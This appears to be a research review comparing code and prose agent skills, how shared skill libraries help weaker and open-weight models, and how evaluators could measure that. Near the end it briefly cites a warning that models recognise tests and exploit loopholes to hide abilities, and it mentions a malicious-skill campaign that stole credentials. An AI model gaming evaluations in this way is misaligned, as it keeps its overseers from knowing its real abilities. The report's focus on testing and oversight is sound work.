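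This is good evidence that code can help a weak model more than prose does, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The four models come from four companies, and GLM-5.2's small gain doesn't fit any simple pattern. The programs also contain Opus 5's interpretation of each skill, and a better-written text might have conveyed that interpretation too. A cleaner experiment would give models of several sizes from one family the same tested procedure as code and as prose.

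In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned completed runs by Opus 4.8 into a mix of programs and written steps, then gave these to DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The models' average scores on SkillsBench rose by 16 to 25 points, bringing them close to Opus's own 69.0%. However, each model was repeating a request that Opus had already handled. When Ni and colleagues changed one thing in the request, such as the input data or the file names, V4 Flash still improved from 54% to 92%, but these changed requests came only from tasks that stronger models had solved.

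Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were also tested with a written procedure made from the same run as the programs. Sonnet scored 54.6% with the programs and 54.1% with the text, and Opus scored 69.0% and 68.5%. Sonnet used 43% fewer tokens with the programs than with the text, and Opus used 46% fewer. So for these strong models, on work they had done before, the choice of form changed token use but hardly affected success. The same comparison with V4 Flash would show how much a weaker model gains from the form alone.

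### Does code make the size of the model irrelevant?

Peilivanidis (2026), in *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, goes further and argues that with coded skills "functional output is invariant across model scale". The position paper promotes Skillware, a framework for packaging Python functions with a description of their inputs, instructions and tests. The claim is true of the function's output for given inputs, but the GPT-3 experiments showed that the caller still matters. The agent's overall chance of success is

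P(success) = P(right function) × P(right inputs) × P(correct result) × P(result used properly)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps going well, and only the third is independent of the model. Suppose the function is always correct and both models always use its result properly. A strong model that picks the right function 99% of the time and the right inputs 98% of the time succeeds in 97% of cases. A weak model with rates of 95% and 80% succeeds in 76%, even though it calls the same code.

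Peilivanidis's own results show that models still differ when they use the Skillware framework, though much less than without it. Llama 4 Maverick passed 6 of 16 tests without Skillware and 15 with it. Among the 12 models in his summary table, scores ranged from 37.5% to 100% without Skillware and from 87.5% to 100% with it. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest score with Skillware, passing 14 tests either way, so the remaining differences don't simply depend on how strong the model is.

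When models were given only the functions, 14.2% of inputs contained errors. Peilivanidis reports that checking inputs against a declared format removed all of these errors. Such a check can reject a word where a number belongs, or a company number that has lost its leading zero. It can't detect a correctly formatted number that belongs to the wrong company. In the scheduling example, a meeting length of 1 instead of 60 would pass a check for whole numbers.

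Peilivanidis developed the framework, and some of his figures conflict. For example, the average pass rate without Skillware is 81.5% in a table but 58.2% in the text. His results are therefore weak evidence for the exact size of the gains.

### Where code breaks

A program depends on details of its environment that a model reading prose instructions can adapt to. On WebArena's shopping site, Wang and colleagues' agent learned a function that sorted products by choosing from a drop-down menu. The function failed on the website of the retailer Target, where the sorting options open in a sidebar. An instruction to "sort by price" would have applied to both sites.

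Even so, code skills did not do worse overall when Wang and colleagues moved the agents to real websites, with ten tasks on each.

| Website | No learned skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Reddit | 40.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| Google Maps | 63.3% | 100% | 93.3% |

The agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually identified when a function didn't suit the new site and rarely tried to use it. A weaker model might keep calling the broken function.

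Programs also fail on cases their author did not foresee. Ni and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 write programs from a skill and a request before it attempted the task. Of 84 tasks, 32 had a program that visibly failed, and another 10 had one that returned a wrong answer without raising an error. Nine of those 10 tasks scored zero. When Sonnet or Opus instead wrote the programs after a completed run, and the system replayed them before use, a program failed in only 11 of 481 later runs.

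Replaying a program on its original inputs can miss errors, however. Three of Sonnet's programs had values from the first request written into the code, so they passed the replay but gave wrong answers when the request changed. A tester should run every function on at least one new case whose correct answer differs from the original.

A visible failure is less harmful if the model can take over. In Ni and colleagues' system, the model receives the error message and the original prose skill, carries out the failed step itself, and then lets the program continue. *SkillCraft* (2026), which tests whether agents can build and reuse skills, suggests how much this kind of recovery matters. It reports that 97% to 99% of executions succeeded when agents saved scripts as reusable skills and called them, but only 68% succeeded when they ran single-use scripts directly. But a weak model can take over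 only if it can follow the prose, so the prose skill's capability floor still applies whenever the code fails.

Code is also a poor choice for a step that requires judgement. A program can search a document for the word "patient", but a letter can reveal someone's illness without using that word. If an author writes fixed rules for such a step, the program will give the same answer every time, but that answer may be wrong.

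### Where prose breaks

Prose is least reliable when a procedure needs long, exact calculations or repeats the same steps many times, because small errors add up.

Wang and colleagues found that agents did much better with code skills than with text skills when several website jobs were combined into longer tasks. They scored each agent by the share of intermediate goals it reached. Averaged over five sites, the agent without learned skills reached 41%, the one with text skills 59% and the one with code skills 80% (own calculation). One task was to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses after she moved house. The agent without skills used all 50 of its steps without finishing, while the agent with text skills finished in 27 steps and the one with code skills in 4.

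The tests included only a few of these long tasks, chosen to bring out repetition, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary requests. But the address task shows why the choice between code and prose matters more as tasks get longer. The text listed the fields to fill in, but the agent still had to find and fill each one. The function for updating an address did all of that in one call.

Weak models may also stop before the end of a prose procedure. Dantanarayana and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 8B do this with the compliance skills. The compiled versions used 2.13 times as many tokens, largely because the model completed the steps it had left out before. Improving the wording did not work as well as compiling the skills in these tests. An automatic search over 45 trials rewrote the skills for GPT-4o, but raised the share of requirements it met only from 32.6% to 37.2%.

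### Skills that combine the two

Many published skills contain both forms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, of which 105 include scripts and 154 include reference documents. In *Skillware*, Fan and Lan (2026) describe the usual division of work, in which the text helps the model decide when it needs an exact transformation and a script carries it out. They use "Skillware" for managed skills in general, not for Peilivanidis's framework.

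A script in the skill's folder is useful only if the agent runs it. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested skills for a company's own programming language and included a language server, a program that can check code as an agent writes it. The agents never called it in 100 tasks and used a different checking script instead. The skill's text should therefore specify when to run each script, and the run log should record whether the model did.

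The text should also include an example of a complete call. In *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (2026), agents succeeded at 16 of 134 tasks with prose skills, and at only 13 with a formal list of each skill's inputs and outputs but not the exact commands. They succeeded at 30 with both the list and the commands. Each version ran only once, but the result makes sense, because a model can have a list of a function's inputs and still write the call incorrectly.

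Scripts add work and some risk. *Scientific Agent Skills* cites a survey which found that skills with scripts were markedly more likely to contain a security weakness than skills with instructions alone, and its rules require tests for every skill that has scripts. This effort is rarely worthwhile for a one-time task but can quickly become so for repeated work. Ni and colleagues calculated that the cost of having a model write the programs was recovered after 1.1 reuses with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus, excluding the cost of human review.

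### A rule for dividing a procedure

Automatic compilers already divide skills by the kind of step. *SkillSmith* (2026) turns numbered procedures into fixed workflows and separate scripts into callable functions, and leaves style advice and background as text. Dantanarayana and colleagues separate the operations a program can perform from those that need a model's interpretation. An author can apply a similar rule by hand to each step:

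1. Write code if the step follows a fixed rule and a program can get its inputs in exact form.
2. Leave the step to the model if the result depends on what a text or picture means. Where possible, have the model choose from a short list of answers.
3. Have code control the order if skipping a step would be costly, even when the model carries out the step itself.
4. Write prose if the author can't list the likely cases or the surroundings change often, and state when the model should stop and ask.

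When a command must run exactly as written but doesn't justify a script, *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises putting the precise command in the text and telling the model not to alter it.

Suppose a shop refunds purchases within 30 days, or within 90 if the goods were faulty. The agent may pay refunds of up to $100, and larger ones go to a manager. A customer writes that her kettle "started leaking from the base" and asks for her money back.

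| Step | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the customer's orders | Code | Her email address identifies them exactly |
| Decide which order she means | Model, choosing from the list | She wrote "the kettle", not an order number |
| Decide whether she reports a fault | Model: "faulty", "not faulty" or "unclear" | Customers describe faults in many ways |
| Count the days and apply the limit | Code | The dates and limits are exact |
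| Pay, refuse or forward the request | Code | The amount decides, and nobody should be able to skip the check |
| Handle an "unclear" answer | Code sends it to an employee | The model must not guess |
| Write the reply | Model, following prose | The tone and details depend on her message |

If the kettle cost $60 and she bought it 47 days ago, the code will refund her when the model labels it "faulty" and refuse when the label is "not faulty". A weak model no longer has to count days, apply the limit for faulty goods or compare amounts, but the refund still depends on how it interprets one sentence. The shop can test that on 100 old emails with known correct labels. If the model often labels a leaking kettle "not faulty", more code around that step won't help, and the shop should give it to a stronger model or an employee.

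## Judging what a shared skill library gives to weaker models

A shop with a good skill for handling refunds can publish the folder for anyone to use with another model. Publishing a skill written with a frontier model, one of the strongest of its day, passes on part of that model's ability if the skill lets a much weaker model do the same work. But if the skill mainly helps models that are already strong, publishing it may leave weaker ones further behind.

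The experiments so far compare models on benchmarks and don't measure what people achieve with public skill libraries, so any conclusion from them about the spread of abilities is an inference.

### What each case predicts

The question matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The makers of closed models keep the weights private and control who uses them.

Suppose an accounting firm uses a closed frontier model to build a library for preparing tax returns, then publishes it. If the library substitutes for ability, open-weight models should soon prepare tax returns about as well as the closed model did before, without further training, and restricting access to the closed model would do little to keep this ability scarce. Guo and colleagues describe their own library similarly, as a way of distilling procedural knowledge from a strong model into smaller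 ones. If the library amplifies ability, open-weight models should improve less, and customers of the strongest models should benefit most.

A shared library can help a weaker model and still widen the gap between it and a stronger one. Which effect matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Competing accounting firms care about the gap between their models when both have the library. Someone who wants to know what anybody can do with a free model should look at the open-weight model's success rate with the library. If that rate is high enough to be useful or harmful, it makes little difference that the best closed model improved even more.

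SkillsBench and SkillForgeBench both included open-weight models. The table shows by how many points some of them trailed the best closed model in the same test and harness. The gaps are this report's own calculations from the published scores, using the strict scores for SkillForgeBench.

| Open-weight model | Test and best closed model | Gap without skills | Gap with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 | 18.1 | 13.3 |
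| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 | 24.0 | 22.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | SkillForgeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5 | 20.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | SkillForgeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.1 |

Skills narrowed Kimi K2.6's gap in SkillsBench, where many tasks depend on one missing piece of knowledge. They doubled it in SkillForgeBench, where an agent has to get many things right at once. Public skill libraries might therefore spread specialist methods more easily than the ability to finish a long job without mistakes.

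How a library was made also affects how well it works for weaker models. In *OpenSkill* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced skills by three methods, and four weaker models used those skills unchanged on SkillsBench. The skills from two of the methods transferred well. The weaker models did worse with skills from the third method, AutoSkill, than with no skills. The paper suggests that the AutoSkill skills were too closely tied to the model that made them.

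Models below the frontier can also produce useful libraries. *WikiSkill* reports that skills developed by Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on a mathematics test from 33.0% to 67.5%. Skills from the larger Qwen-3.6-27B raised it to 73.9%.

### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers often express the gap as a lag, the time that open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag at four months in May 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. It compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is six months under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated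 score.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months in computer-security abilities, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks and the 7-month figure from long simulations. In one 32-step simulation, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a technical ability or the ability to sustain a long plan.

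The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rated it as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has more recent figures, which put the lag at 6 to 7 months for computer security (October 2026) and about 7 months for a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026). Each figure covers a single subject, so they don't show that the overall lag has grown.

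AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. When CAISI left out a few lines of prompt from GLM-5.2's developer that only set the format of the answer, scores on its mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that CAISI's and Epoch AI's figures are incomplete because both use simple standard setups. For coding tasks, the model gets a command line and a fixed token budget instead of a full harness like those used in its training.

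A better setup could help closed models just as much or more, since they also gained more from skills when run in their makers' own harnesses. Other errors make the lag of open-weight models look smaller than it is. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it adds that poor hosting by outside providers may make open-weight models look worse than they are.

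An invented example shows how leaving out adapted skills could distort a lag in either direction. Suppose these are the best closed models at bookkeeping over one year:

| Closed model released in | Success without skills | Success with the library |
|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 45% |
| April | 38% | 54% |
| July | 46% | 63% |
| October | 55% | 72% |

An open-weight model released in October succeeds 38% of the time without skills, the same as April's closed model, so it lags by six months. If a version of the library adapted to the open-weight model raises its success rate to 63%, it matches what July's closed model achieves with the library, and the lag shrinks to three months. If the adapted library raises it only to 45%, it matches what January's closed model achieves with the library, and the lag grows to nine months. The scores without skills don't show whether the library shortens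 or lengthens the lag.

### Testing a weaker model at its best

An evaluator who wants to know what a weaker model can do in practice should test it with good skills as well as bare. The work has four parts:

1. Collect the best available skills for the tasks and have a strong model adapt them to the weaker one, using practice tasks only.
2. Run the weaker model and a strong reference model on fresh tasks, each with and without skills. The reference model should also get the skills and harness that suit it best.
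3. Publish all four success rates, the date, the version of the library and the cost of adapting it.
4. Repeat the test when a better library or a better way of adapting skills appears.

Adapting skills to a weaker model can change whether they help it. In the household game used by Yu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model performed worse with the original skills but much better with skills adapted to it.

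The library's version matters because new skills are only one possible reason for a change in a model's score. If an open-weight model passes 45% of tasks in March and 60% in September, the evaluator can rerun it with the March library to find out whether the new skills caused the improvement. The other possible causes are the harness, the test and chance, since the model's weights haven't changed.

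A score with adapted skills is still not a maximum, because someone else may adapt them better. It also overstates what most users will get, since few will adapt a library. Also running the model with the unchanged public library would give a better idea of ordinary use.

The evaluator should also report the cost of each success, because a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved.

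In dangerous fields, an official institute can run such tests in private and publish the scores without the adapted skills, since releasing those skills could spread the ability it was trying to measure.

### Abilities that grow after release

A test before release can only cover the skills that exist at the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Their overview of recent developments gives two examples: refining a model for specific tasks and letting it use more computing power for its answers. Skill libraries aren't one of them, but they also improve results without repeating the initial training.

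In the same overview, Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, because models have become better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them. An early test could also miss what a model can do with a skill library that appears later, although the overview doesn't make that connection.

The official measurements of the lag don't cover skill libraries by name either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute tests open-source models partly to understand "capability diffusion", which is close to the question here, but AISI's July article on the lag doesn't mention skill libraries. The settings CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 include the system prompt and the amount of reasoning, but not a skill library.

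Developers also have their own safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. To cover shared libraries, a framework would need to commit the company to retesting a released model with skills that other people have written since. A general promise to test models with tools before release would not be enough.

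If a retest of a closed model shows a new danger, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights. It therefore makes sense to test an open-weight model with adapted skills before its release, and to leave a margin for better skills that may be written later. Nobody yet has the data to set the size of that margin.

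### Who can adapt a skill and who can inspect it

The method of Lan and colleagues requires a strong model that has already solved some of the tasks, which slows the spread of abilities to weaker models. It therefore can't pass on an ability that no available model has. A group with only a weak model may be unable to start, and weak models have been poor at rewriting skills for themselves.

But only one group has to adapt a skill. Once it publishes the result, everyone else can copy the files with almost no effort. The strong model can also be open-weight, like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Yu and colleagues used to fit skills to smaller models. Some of the adaptation has to be repeated, because a skill adapted to one weak model may not suit another and new models appear every few months. Overall, the need for a strong model probably delays the spread of a method more than it prevents it.

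An advantage of skills is that people can read them. Li's survey classifies text and code skills as inspectable, but not sets of trained weights. People can check such weights only by watching how a model behaves with them, and the weights work only with a compatible base model. The operators of a skill registry can read a skill to see what procedure it would pass on before deciding whether to accept it. An institute can test exactly the files that the public is using.

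This helps only if somebody looks at the skills. *SoK*, by Jiang and colleagues, describes a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace and stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser passwords. Nobody can closely read all the roughly two million public skills that Li and colleagues counted for SkillsBench. Removing a malicious skill from a registry also doesn't delete the copies people have already made.

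Reading a skill also doesn't show how well a particular model can carry it out. A registry could ask authors to publish the success rates of at least one strong and one weak model, with and without the skill. People who run weaker models could then see whether the skill helped a model like theirs, and evaluators could see which skills to test first.
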